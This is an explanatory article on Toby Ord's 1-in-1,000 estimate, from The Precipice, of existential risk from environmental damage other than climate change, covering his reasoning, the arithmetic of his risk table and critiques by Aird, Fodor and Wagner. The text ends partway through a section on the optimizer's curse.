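# Toby Ord's 1-in-1,000 estimate for existential risk from environmental damage

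## What the figure measures and how much it adds to the 1-in-6 total

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the probability that various dangers will permanently end humanity's prospects over the next 100 years. He puts the risk from "other environmental damage" at about 1 in 1,000. This category covers overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. Climate change has a separate entry, also at 1 in 1,000. Ord's estimate for all the dangers together is about 1 in 6.

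### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example. A worldwide collapse of civilisation would also qualify if people could never recover from it, and so would an unrecoverable dystopia. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe, which Ord's table expresses as a probability over the next 100 years.

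If failing harvests killed four billion people and left the survivors at a medieval standard of living for five centuries, but their descendants then rebuilt, the episode would not count as an existential catastrophe. Ord expressly excludes "new dark ages for humanity or the natural world", though he thinks they would be terrible. Someone could therefore accept his 1-in-1,000 estimate while expecting environmental damage to kill a great many people and wipe out a large share of the world's species this century.

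People often shorten "existential catastrophe" to "extinction", as the Phys.org article's headline does. Robert Wiblin did the same when he interviewed Ord for the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (*#72*; Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), but Ord included irrevocable collapse in his answer. The difference matters for environmental damage because a permanent collapse is easier to imagine than the death of everyone.

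Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, he told Wiblin and colleagues, that is the last moment when a deflection programme or a food stockpile could still have worked. By the same rule, ecological damage that passed the point of no return in 2110 and brought down civilisation in 2300 would fall within Ord's hundred years.

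### The table

Ord's estimates appear together in Table 6.1 of the book. Michael Aird (2020), a researcher who worked with Convergence Analysis, collected them in a public database of existential risk estimates and converted the odds to percentages.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
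| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| **Other environmental damage** | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 | 3% |
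| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 | 3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | about 1 in 6 | 17% |
| **Total existential risk** | about 1 in 6 | 17% |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by people. "Unaligned" artificial intelligence is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. "Naturally" is in quotation marks because Ord does not class these pandemics as a natural risk, since air travel and other social changes have altered how diseases arise and spread. "Other anthropogenic risks" includes nanotechnology, dystopian scenarios, hostile or accidental contact with alien life, and radical scientific experiments. The two totals at the bottom match because the natural risks are too small to change the rounded figure.

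### What kind of number it is

The entries in Ord's table are credences, or degrees of belief stated as probabilities. Nobody can calculate a rate by counting how often per century environmental damage has destroyed a species' long-term potential. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he kept his subjective estimates in this table, separate from the scientific figures in the chapters on each risk. He did not expect readers of those chapters to feel compelled to share his estimates. He published them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a book on the subject and call a risk "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or something far higher.

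Even estimates for the best-measured danger depend on some of this judgement. Astronomers put the chance of an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hitting the Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, and much lower for the coming one, since they have tracked the large asteroids and found none on course. But it is much less certain whether people would survive an impact, for example by stockpiling food. Ord splits his estimate for nuclear war into a 5% chance of full-scale war over the century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which multiply to 1 in 1,000. Aird's database contains no such breakdown for other environmental damage.

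The estimates also allow for how people will respond to the dangers. If the world kept mostly ignoring them, Ord would put the total at about 1 in 3. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets, and he expects humanity to remove one, which brings the total to 1 in 6. The reasons he gave Wiblin and colleagues mainly concern AI and engineered pandemics, where he thinks near misses will frighten people into action. The environmental figure also allows for a response, but Ord's factor of two applies to the total, so doubling the environmental figure isn't a sound way to estimate the business-as-usual risk.

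Ord says in the caption to the table that the estimates should show the right order of magnitude, but that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". His 1-in-1,000 estimate for other environmental damage could therefore easily be as low as about 1 in 3,000 or as high as about 1 in 300.

Aird found that margin surprisingly narrow. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), he argued that even after a decade of thought, a person might reasonably be unsure how many zeros such a number should have. He added that the uncertainty differs from risk to risk. Asteroid estimates draw on evidence and fairly well-established models, and a risk already put at 1 in 10 cannot turn out to be a hundred times higher, though it could be far lower. Other environmental damage has no such models, and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 could be far too high or far too low.

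A commenter on Aird's post offered an explanation for the factor of 3. Many of Ord's entries are powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between consecutive powers of ten is the lower one multiplied by the square root of 10, about 3.16. Any credence between roughly 1 in 3,160 and 1 in 316 therefore rounds to 1 in 1,000, so "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" mean the same thing.

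That explains what the caption means, at least for the entries that are powers of ten (1 in 30 and 1 in 50 are not). It does not show that Ord is justified in making the claim, which was Aird's worry. The commenter doubted that anyone could check, because the events are too few, too unlikely and too far off to test Ord's calibration on them. The commenter thought the best available test would be to score Ord on other predictions and hope that the result also applies to these.

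### How much the row contributes

The total does not come from simply adding up the rows. Addition gives 19.0%, which is too high if the dangers are independent, because it counts twice any century in which two of them would have struck. Independence here means that the occurrence of one catastrophe leaves the chances of the others unchanged. On that assumption, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each. Taking natural risk as a single item and following the order of the table:

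0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.9667 × 0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.98 ≈ 0.8215

This leaves a 17.8% chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Changing only the environmental entry has the following effect.

| Chance assigned to other environmental damage | Total existential risk |
|---|---|
| Zero | 17.76% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 17.79% |
| 1 in 1,000 (Ord) | 17.85% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 18.01% |
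| 1 in 100 | 18.59% |

Removing environmental damage from Ord's table lowers the total risk by 0.08 percentage points. Rounding the total from 17.8% to 1 in 6, or 16.7%, lowers it by more than a point, about fourteen times as much. Even if the environmental risk were 1 in 100, ten times Ord's estimate, the total would be 18.6%, which is still roughly 1 in 6 or 1 in 5.

The risks are unlikely to be independent, since if humanity handles one badly, it may well handle others badly. This changes the total, but however the catastrophes overlap, an environmental catastrophe with a probability of 0.1% adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance that at least one happens. It adds nothing if it would happen only in centuries when another catastrophe would have happened anyway.

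Environmental damage could also act as an existential risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without having to cause one itself. If shortages of water or farmland made a nuclear war more likely, the extra risk would belong in the nuclear row, so the 1-in-1,000 figure would leave it out. On Aird's reading of his remarks, Ord thinks total existential risk would be about 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower in a world where climate change "wasn't an issue", compared with the 0.1 points in the climate row. Great-power war has no row, but Ord imagines that about a tenth of the total risk would disappear without it. Aird lists no equivalent guess for other environmental damage, so the table doesn't show how much total risk would fall if that damage stopped.

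### Where disagreement about the total comes from

Anyone disputing the 1-in-6 total will naturally start with Ord's estimates for unaligned AI and engineered pandemics. Changing the AI estimate by Ord's own factor of 3 in either direction, with the other estimates fixed, moves the total to between about 12% and 36%. Doing the same for engineered pandemics moves it to between 16% and 23.5%.

James Fodor's 2020 critical review of *The Precipice* concentrates on AI and engineered pandemics and leaves the environmental estimate aside. Fodor broke each danger into a chain of steps that would all have to occur, gave each step a probability and multiplied the probabilities. For a pandemic to cause extinction, for example, a lethal enough pathogen has to be biologically possible, someone has to become able to make it, someone has to make and release it, and both public policy and medicine have to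 fail. As Aird records them, Fodor's results are 0.0002% for extinction through engineered pandemics, compared with Ord's 3%, and 0.05% for existential catastrophe through unaligned AI, compared with Ord's 10%.

Putting Fodor's two figures into Ord's table lowers the total from 17.8% to about 5.6%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" anthropogenic categories. The substitution is a little rough, because Fodor's pandemic figure covers only extinction and his AI figure covers only one route to disaster. Fodor himself warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously, and commenters disputed several of his inputs. They included the AI researcher Rohin Shah, whose estimate of AI risk was substantially higher. Still, this kind of disagreement shifts the total by about twelve percentage points, far more than the roughly 0.1 points the environmental row contributes.

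Fodor complained more generally that Ord never explains how he derived his probabilities, which gives critics little to examine. That complaint applies equally to the environmental figure.

The estimate matters more for ranking the dangers than for the total. Ord rates other environmental damage as great an existential risk as nuclear war or climate change, and ten times as great as naturally arising pandemics. Aird tentatively suspects that the figure is too high, but he considered what would follow if it were about right. At the time, the seven problems that 80,000 Hours recommended working on included nuclear security and extreme climate change but not other environmental damage. Aird asked whether the organisation should write a profile of other environmental damage, and whether some people should shift their careers and donations towards it. He also pointed out that Ord's estimates bear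 mainly on the scale of a problem. They don't measure how much an extra year of work or an extra million dollars would achieve. Two dangers that both stand at 1 in 1,000 could merit very different efforts if thousands of people already work on one of them.

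## Ord's case for 1 in 1,000

Ord gives his reasons in chapter 4 of *The Precipice*, where the section on environmental damage follows those on nuclear war and climate change. He sees little existential risk in population growth or in running out of resources, and somewhat more in the loss of biodiversity. He does not calculate the 1-in-1,000 figure in his risk table from any of this.

### Population

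Around 1970 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), predicted that within decades there would be "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support ...". The world's population growth had been accelerating since about 1800, and Ehrlich did not believe farmers could keep up.

Plant breeders produced high-yielding wheat and rice, farmers grew the new varieties with more fertiliser and irrigation, and the food supply grew faster than the population. The population growth rate has also fallen since its peak in 1968, because people in most of the world now have fewer children.

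Ord thinks a large population could still do harm, even though Ehrlich's predictions failed. The projection he used has the population reaching about 11 billion by 2100, far more than the Earth has ever supported, and each person will probably strain the environment more as they grow richer. Rowe (2024), reviewing the book for *Professional Security*, is similarly cautious, writing that the prophets of famine have been wrong "so far".

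The United Nations has since lowered its projection. Its 2024 revision has the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declining slightly. The change from 11 billion is only about 6%, and wealth could easily swamp it. Going from today's 8.2 billion or so to 10.3 billion adds about a quarter to the number of people, whereas consumption per person would more than triple in 60 years if it grew at 2% a year. (Damage need not rise in step with consumption, since cleaner technology can break the link.)

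Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, objects to Ord's order of priorities. It reports that many scientists regard population growth as a main cause of species loss, through habitat clearing, overhunting and overfishing. This is a fair point about causes, but it doesn't change the estimate, because a catastrophe in which overpopulation made ecosystems fail would still count towards the 1 in 1,000.

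### Resources

Ord thinks resource depletion is unlikely to threaten humanity's potential. Running short of fossil fuels might even lower existential risk, because people would burn less of them and warm the planet less.

Ord estimates that the world has about 26 million litres of accessible fresh water per person and that desalinating seawater costs about $1 per 1,000 litres. At that price, 50 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing would cost someone about $18 a year. Growing a kilogram of wheat takes more than 1,000 litres, so a farmer who relied entirely on desalinated water would spend over a dollar on water for each kilogram, several times what wheat normally sells for. Desalination can therefore keep people from dying of thirst, but it would be a very expensive way to water crops. Grain at several times its usual price would be a disaster for the poor, but it would fall well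 short of an existential catastrophe.

Ord's argument about metals relies on prices. As a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it, recycle more and look for substitutes. This happens gradually, even if nobody foresees the shortage, which is partly why forecasts that divide known reserves by yearly use tend to fail.

Ord allows one possible exception, a material that is rare, essential, irreplaceable and difficult to recycle. Crops cannot grow without phosphorus and nothing can replace it, but it does not qualify because phosphate rock is not rare. Ord knows of no material that meets all four conditions, and he leaves the possibility open because nobody has searched systematically enough to rule it out.

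### Biodiversity

People often call the present loss of species the sixth mass extinction. A mass extinction is a geologically brief episode in which at least about 75% of species die out, and the fossil record contains five. Ord compares the present with those five by the share of species lost and by the rate of loss. Only about 1% of species have gone extinct so far, but species are disappearing 10 to 100 times faster than they did during the earlier mass extinctions.

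Ord compares today's extinction rate with the rates during the worst episodes in the history of life. This is easy to confuse with the more common comparison to ordinary times. The Hindu, for example, reports an estimate by the UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES that today's rate is at least tens to hundreds of times above the average of the past 10 million years. Ord's claim is much stronger because his baseline is higher.

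It is also shakier, because geologists can rarely date an ancient extinction to within a few thousand years. If most of the deaths happened in one millennium but geologists can only place them within a 50,000-year span, the average rate they calculate will be fifty times too low. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that ancient temperature records have the same problem, because the measurements are many thousands of years apart and could miss sharp spikes in between.

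Biologists also disagree about the count. Dasgupta, Raven and McIvor (2019) say the Earth is already "well into a sixth mass extinction episode". They cite the Living Planet Index, a measure of wildlife abundance that fell by about 60% between 1970 and 2012. The index averages the percentage changes in monitored vertebrate populations, so its fall does not mean that 60% of the world's animals vanished. A population can also shrink by 60% without its species dying out.

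The best evidence that Ord's 1% is too low comes from invertebrates. In 2022 Robert Cowie and colleagues pointed out that the Red List, the standard register of threatened species, has assessed nearly all birds and mammals but only a tiny fraction of invertebrates. It listed 882 extinctions since about 1500, or 0.04% of the roughly 2 million known species. Cowie and colleagues estimated 7.5% to 13% by extrapolating from mollusc losses to other groups, a step they themselves called bold. Many land snails live on a single island or hillside, where one introduced predator can wipe them out, and it isn't obvious that beetles or flies have fared as badly.

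By contrast, John Wiens and Kristen Saban questioned in 2025 whether a sixth mass extinction is happening, since documented extinctions over the last 500 years amount to less than 0.1% of known species and a mass extinction requires 75%. Their figure depends on what biologists have documented, the weakness that Cowie and colleagues had identified. The true share probably lies between the two estimates, as does Ord's 1%.

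At the rate Cowie and colleagues estimate, the world would lose 75% of its species in about 3,000 to 5,000 years. At the rate of extinctions recorded on the Red List, it would take more than 800,000 years. Neither rate would bring losses close to 75% within Ord's hundred years, although extinctions could speed up. In *Extinctions*, a history of such losses, Hannah would also count the even larger number of species under severe threat. If most of those died out this century, straight-line projections from the past 500 years would greatly underestimate the rate of loss.

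However, Ord thinks the number of species matters less for humanity's survival than ecosystem services, such as purifying water, renewing soil, pollinating crops and keeping the air breathable. A count of species gives the same weight to a rare orchid as to a soil microbe that whole harvests depend on. It also misses local losses. If a wetland plant disappears from one river basin but survives in another, the global count stays the same, but the first basin may lose its clean water.

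Pollination is an example of an ecosystem service that could fail without threatening everyone. Wiblin and colleagues cite an estimate from the book that losing all pollinators, including honeybees, would cut global crop production by only 3% to 8%. Staple grains mostly rely on wind or pollinate themselves. Production of fruit, nuts and many vegetables would fall much more, so diets would worsen by more than the percentage suggests, but the world would still have most of its calories.

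Other services are harder to assess, because an ecosystem may not weaken in proportion to what it loses. In 1981 Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an aircraft. Removing the first few rivets hardly changes the chance of a crash, but at some number that nobody can specify, the aircraft breaks apart. If ecosystems behave like this, a long run of harmless losses provides little reassurance that the next will be harmless. The comparison doesn't show that all ecosystems behave like this, or that the failure of one would cause the others to fail.

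Scale also makes it hard to derive an existential catastrophe from ecological damage. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that for any disaster it is worth asking how it would reach all humans. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war can do so by throwing up particles that spread around the globe in the upper atmosphere, dimming the sun and shortening the growing season. Ord was not talking about ecosystems, but the question applies to them too. The damage from a ruined fishery or an exhausted plain stays regional unless something spreads it, and he identifies nothing that would spread it everywhere. He says only that these risks are poorly understood, and that continued pressure on the environment could produce large ones that nobody currently foresees.

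### From an unknown mechanism to a number

Ord's confidence that natural risks are small comes from the length of human history. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 500 million. The true risk must therefore be much lower, and Ord concludes from this record that it is below about 1 in 2,000 per century.

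Humans have put industrial-scale pressure on the environment for less than three centuries. The same calculation over two and a half centuries gives very different results.

| Assumed risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries | Chance of surviving 2.5 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | effectively zero | 18% |
| 10% | effectively zero | 77% |
| 1% | about 1 in 500 million | 97.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 99.75% |
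| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 99.98% |

The long record all but excludes a 1% natural risk, but the short one is little help in distinguishing a 1% risk from a risk of 1 in 10,000, because humanity would almost certainly have survived either. Even with a 50% risk per century, it would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of surviving. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this does not mean human-caused risks are high, only that history provides less reassurance about them than about asteroids and volcanoes.

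Wiblin raised an objection to inferring risk from survival: only survivors can look at the record, so they will always find that they survived. Ord replied that survivors can still learn from how long they have lasted. If the risk per century were high, nearly everyone who ever wondered about it would be living early in their species' history, and hardly anyone would be 2,000 centuries in. Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, doubted this, since a very young species might not yet be clever enough to ask. Ord conceded that the reasoning gets complicated and that some theories of observer selection, if true, would cause problems for parts of the book. The objection concerns natural risks, since environmental damage has too short a history to support an argument from survival.

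Koehler suggested that surviving past upheavals is some evidence of human resilience, and Ord agreed. People lived through ice ages and the warming that ended them, and the most recent of those warmings, around 12,000 years ago, seems to have helped agriculture begin. But Ord noted that none of this experience was in climates hotter than today's. People have also seen many local ecosystems collapse, but they could usually move or trade for food, which would help much less if the damage were worldwide.

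So the record is consistent with a high risk, but the chapter describes no mechanism that would produce one. Ord's reasoning about climate change shows how he gets from there to a number. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no effect of warming that could plausibly cause extinction or irrevocable collapse. In the models he looked at, substantial parts of the world stayed habitable even at 20°C of warming. His 1 in 1,000 for climate came mainly from the possibility that the models were missing something. He imagined humanity being destroyed by climate change and protesting that nobody could have known, which he said would look pretty foolish after people had changed the planet so radically.

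His example was nuclear winter. People worried from 1945 that nuclear weapons might end the world, but scientists didn't identify the most plausible way for this to happen until 1982 and 1983. Ord thinks the early worriers were reasonable, even though they had no correct mechanism. Damage to the ozone layer is a similar case, and an environmental one. Industry had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone.

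Ord argued from unknown mechanisms when discussing climate, and his conclusion on other environmental damage follows the same pattern. In a passage Rowe quotes, he writes that the environment is under such pressure that there may be "some as yet unknown consequence that would threaten our survival". Rowe takes him to mean that environmental damage may be the greatest of the chapter's three threats, but the table gives all three the same odds.

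This explains why Ord's estimate is above zero, but not why he chose 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Ord calls his figures subjective and does not claim that the chapter's arguments are enough to choose between them.

His other estimates do suggest limits. He puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000, and it would be odd to rate an unprecedented pressure on the whole planet below dangers that humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries. The upper limit is his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. He puts that risk so high largely because somebody might deliberately design a disease to kill as many people as possible, and environmental damage such as soil erosion involves no such intent. Between those limits, 1 in 1,000 is a natural round number, though 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000 would fit about as well, and both are within the factor of 3 that he allows.

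Ord's environmental row overlaps awkwardly with his separate row for unforeseen anthropogenic risks, which he puts at 1 in 30. According to Rowe, Ord's reason for that row is that scientists who tried in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of them. If the environmental row mainly stands for unforeseen effects, some of its risk could just as well belong there. The best way to separate the two is by cause. A surprise from a known pressure, such as the loss of soil organisms, goes under environmental damage, and a danger from a technology nobody has yet imagined goes under unforeseen risks. The rows are then distinct, but the 1 in 1,000 becomes a guess about how many surprises environmental pressures could produce.

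### Ord's recommendations and later views

An appendix to the book lists some fifty policy and research ideas, three of which concern environmental damage. Ord wants researchers to find out whether any kind of resource depletion currently poses an existential risk. He also wants a better understanding of regional and global biodiversity loss and how it compares with past extinctions. Finally, he proposes a database of existing biological diversity that would preserve the genetic material of threatened species.

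The list fits an estimate that rests on ignorance. Two of the proposals are meant to produce knowledge, and the genetic database is a form of insurance. None would directly slow the damage, whereas his climate proposals include funding clean energy and returning the United States to the Paris Agreement. Elsewhere in the appendix he recommends research into food substitutes, in case the world's ability to supply food falls severely and for a long time. Such substitutes would help after an ecological collapse whatever its cause, which is useful because nobody knows what the mechanism would be.

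Ord returned to his estimates in a 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He reviewed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, which he called four of the biggest risks. He now considers the existential risk from climate change lower, for two reasons. Emissions are heading between the lower two of the four standard pathways, well below the worst one, which many of the direst predictions assume. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential risk lay at the extremes, so a narrower range reduces it.

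Ord rated nuclear risk, by contrast, as "up". He cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He gave no new odds for climate change or nuclear war. But he had put both at 1 in 1,000 in 2020 and has since judged that the climate risk fell and the nuclear risk rose, so the three equal figures in the table no longer match his stated views. Other environmental damage was not among the four risks he reviewed, so he neither revised nor reaffirmed its 1 in 1,000 there.

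In the same talk he distinguished between estimates that fall because the world has become safer, as it did when emissions were cut, and estimates that fall because the world turns out to have been safer all along, as it did when the range for warming narrowed. Research on extinction could lower the environmental estimate in the second way. If invertebrate losses turned out to be close to the Red List's figure, for instance, there would be less reason to fear a hidden collapse.

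His more recent interviews have focused on AI. He returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast for a fourth time to discuss how AI companies' growing use of computing power affects governance, and in July 2026 he talked to Wiblin about the mistakes people make in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

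## The case that the risk is lower

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird was surprised that Ord rated other environmental damage as risky as nuclear war and climate change, and ten times as risky as naturally arising pandemics. He suspected that the figure was too high and that such damage was less dangerous than either nuclear war or climate change, but said he had no real argument for this and had spent especially little time on the subject.

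He trusted his reaction to the pandemic estimate even less, since he doubted his intuition could tell a terrible pandemic from one that ended humanity's potential. He did not dismiss that reaction entirely, partly because humanity's long record of survival is better evidence against extinction than against permanent collapse. Even if his reaction is right, the pandemic estimate could be too low rather than the environmental estimate too high.

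The fullest argument for a lower figure is Tandena Wagner's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* (2026). Wagner writes for the EcoResilience Initiative, which looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity and has no obvious interest in playing down ecological collapse. Wagner considers three routes to extinction: the failure of the living systems people depend on, the exhaustion of a critical resource, and cascading collapse, in which the failure of one ecosystem sets off failures in others. Wagner thinks all three are technically possible but "essentially" a non-issue, and gives no probability for any of them.

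### How many species people need

Wagner estimates how many species a region needs for each ecosystem service, usually between 1 and 20, and multiplies this by the number of biomes in the world. A biome is a type of living environment, such as tundra or mangrove swamp. The world has between 85 and 500, depending on how finely one divides it.

The species counts for each service come from an earlier post in the same series, Wagner's *Present day benefits of nature to humanity*. Wagner assigns 15 species to flood control: five fast-growing trees to anchor a riverbank, five shrubby plants behind them and five more plants higher up to slow the water. For fishing, Wagner cuts the count from several hundred to between 20 and 50, reasoning that markets sell whatever edible fish people catch. Wagner admits that the numbers for pest control came "from thin air".

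Wagner's totals imply about 88 species per biome at the low end and 163 at the high end:

88 × 85 = 7,480

163 × 500 = 81,500

These are 0.09% and 0.94% of the roughly 8.7 million species. Wagner rounds the range to between 5,000 and 100,000 species, or at most about 1% of the total. Wagner estimates that an ordinary habitable hectare contains 50 to 150 species, so each biome would need to keep only about as many species as now live in one such hectare.

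Wagner lists several flaws in this estimate. It counts some species more than once, because one species can provide several services or live in several biomes. Some biomes, such as salt lakes, would also never provide every service. The estimate leaves out some services too, including the supporting ones that the others depend on. Wagner thinks the result is too low to keep services running worldwide, though more than enough for "a handful of humans to survive".

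A commenter who had written a thesis on valuing natural resources raised the more serious problem that species that seem redundant act as insurance. A drought that kills one kind of tree on a riverbank, for example, may spare another. Wagner agreed that the calculation leaves this out and assumes "perfect knowledge and handpicked extinctions".

Wagner also replied with a rule of thumb that an ecosystem that loses half its species keeps about 75% of its stability, and one that loses three-quarters keeps about 50%. Each halving removes 25 percentage points of stability. If that continued, none would be left after four halvings, when about 6% of species would remain. The pattern probably breaks down at such extremes, but it gives little reason to think 1% would be enough. By the end of the exchange, Wagner was guessing at 1–10% and felt "more comfortable" with 20–30%.

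The assumption that people could choose which species survive matters a great deal. If extinctions were instead random, a service provided by *n* species would have a chance of about 1 − *f*ⁿ of continuing after a share *f* of all species died out. This assumes that one surviving species is enough to keep the service going.

| Share of species lost | Service with 5 species | Service with 20 species | Service with 100 species |
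|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

If species went extinct at random, most services would continue with half of all species gone, but with 99% gone, a service that 20 species now provide would fail in about four regions out of five. In reality, specialists tend to disappear before generalists, and species with the same weakness tend to disappear together. One surviving species may also be too scarce to do the work of 20.

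Wagner compares the estimate with two others. The European Space Agency's MELiSSA project, which is developing a closed life-support system for astronauts, suggests a minimum of about 25 species, not counting microbes. The researcher John Halstead thinks about 10% of current biodiversity would suffice, which would be some 870,000 species, ten times Wagner's upper total.

Little evidence supports Halstead's 10%, so it is best read as another guess rather than a check on Wagner's. Wagner traces the figure to a footnote in Halstead's report on climate change, which is part of the *Supplementary Materials*, the background research for the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*. Wagner calls the figure "arbitrary" and a back-of-the-napkin estimate. Halstead (2022) summarizes the report in *Climate change and longtermism*, where he calls the risk of ecosystem collapse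 destroying world agriculture "minimal" and gives no minimum number of species.

It hardly matters which guess is right over Ord's hundred years, because even the high extinction rates discussed earlier would take thousands of years to remove 75% of species, and all these thresholds except Wagner's most cautious one allow for a greater loss than that. There is also evidence that many ecosystem services need little biodiversity. The Breakthrough Institute's *Does wildlife loss threaten civilization?* reports no clear relationship between biodiversity and either flood protection or water quality, and notes that non-native generalists can often replace native species in providing services. Greater plant diversity does sometimes help, for example with carbon storage.

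Wagner takes most seriously the possibility that a few critical species could still disappear early. Wagner's example is nitrogen from the air, which most plants can use only after certain bacteria convert it. Only about 20,000 plant species host such bacteria, but many of the bacteria live freely in soil and water, and factories already make nitrogen fertiliser without them.

Wagner's calculation also covers only human survival, while Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. If a few thousand people lived on among 80,000 species and their descendants could never rebuild, that would still be an existential catastrophe. Wagner says that civilisation as a whole is safe, but a minimum for survival can't establish that.

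### Resources and soil

Ord and Wagner both doubt that running out of resources threatens humanity's potential, so this part of Wagner's argument mostly adds figures. Wagner estimates that the supply of phosphorus will last 1,000 years and notes that producers lose 30% of it during extraction and processing, some of which could be saved. Recovering phosphorus from wastewater costs about twice as much as mining it.

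A phosphorus supply that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use would last only about 150 years if use grew by 2% a year. That is still longer than the century Ord's estimate covers, and rising prices would slow the growth in use. Supply interruptions seem a more immediate danger, because about 70% of known reserves are in Morocco. An embargo or a war there could cause a food crisis even with nearly all the phosphorus still in the ground.

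Wagner says that half of the world's topsoil has a lifespan of at least 1,000 years, but that figure doesn't measure how much farmland could wear out this century. Wagner argues that farmers can keep depleted land productive indefinitely with fertiliser, irrigation and calcium carbonate, which counteracts acidity, and that they can slow or reverse the damage by planting cover crops, ploughing less or leaving crop residues on the field. Wagner at first supposed that someone could invent much faster ways to repair soil, but later added a correction saying that the process is fundamentally slow.

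These remedies make starvation from soil loss unlikely while industry and trade keep working. They would be much less useful to survivors of some other disaster, who would have worn-out soil and no fertiliser factories.

### Whether collapse spreads

Wagner's evidence against cascading collapse comes from places where people or volcanoes destroyed nearly everything. Examples include the sites of major eruptions, forests in Vietnam that American forces sprayed with the herbicide Agent Orange, and mountains whose tops mining companies removed. According to Wagner, neighbouring ecosystems did not collapse in any of these cases, and the devastated areas tended to recover in 40 to 80 years.

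Wagner also searched for the worst documented cascades and found only six. In one, a die-off of starfish let sea urchins multiply and strip a kelp forest bare. In another, deforestation and rising temperatures are drying out parts of the Amazon, and the resulting fires are turning forest into savanna. These are drastic changes, but Wagner found no case in which they made a neighboring ecosystem collapse. In a passage quoted in *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, Halstead similarly notes that the first Polynesian settlers in Hawaii wiped out many species without causing a catastrophic collapse, even within the islands.

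This is good evidence that local destruction usually stays local, but weaker evidence about destruction everywhere at once. A ruined hillside recovers partly because birds and wind bring seeds and animals walk in from the nearest intact forest. If the surrounding land were equally degraded, recovery could take far longer.

Wagner uses the Netherlands as an example of a whole country living with depleted nature. It scores 28% on the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which compares the abundance of native species with what it would be without human disturbance, and a Dutch environmental atlas puts its remaining biodiversity at 15%. Yet it has the fifth-highest GDP per person in Europe and shows no obvious sign of ecological collapse.

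But the Netherlands doesn't depend only on Dutch nature. Its farmers feed livestock partly on imported soya, and much of its water arrives in rivers that rise in other countries. The Dutch example shows that a rich society can prosper with very little biodiversity of its own while it trades with places that have more, but if the whole world scored 28%, there would be no such places.

Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, describes early findings in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that radical changes in ecosystems often trigger one another, and that larger and more complex ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely. If so, small sites that recovered are a poor guide to what would happen to the Amazon. Wagner accepts that ecosystems probably become more prone to collapse as they weaken, but expects people to notice and protect the few species that sustain them.

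Wagner also asks what could drive 99% of species to extinction, and suggests a war, a bioweapon or an extreme change in climate. In that case ecological collapse would result from another catastrophe, and most of the risk would belong in other rows of Ord's table.

Wagner's evidence is strongest against the dangers people have already named, most of which Ord also thought were small. Ord's 1-in-1,000 estimate rests largely on the chance of an effect that nobody has yet identified, and Wagner says only that no other kind of ecological risk comes to mind. Many local disasters have happened without revealing such an effect, which should lower that chance somewhat, but they can't rule out an effect that appears only at a global scale.

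### Inflation from ranking

Ord's estimate might also be too high for a statistical reason. In June 2026 the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that lists of existential risks suffer from the optimizer's curse. When someone ranks uncertain estimates, the items at the top tend to be there partly because errors pushed them up.

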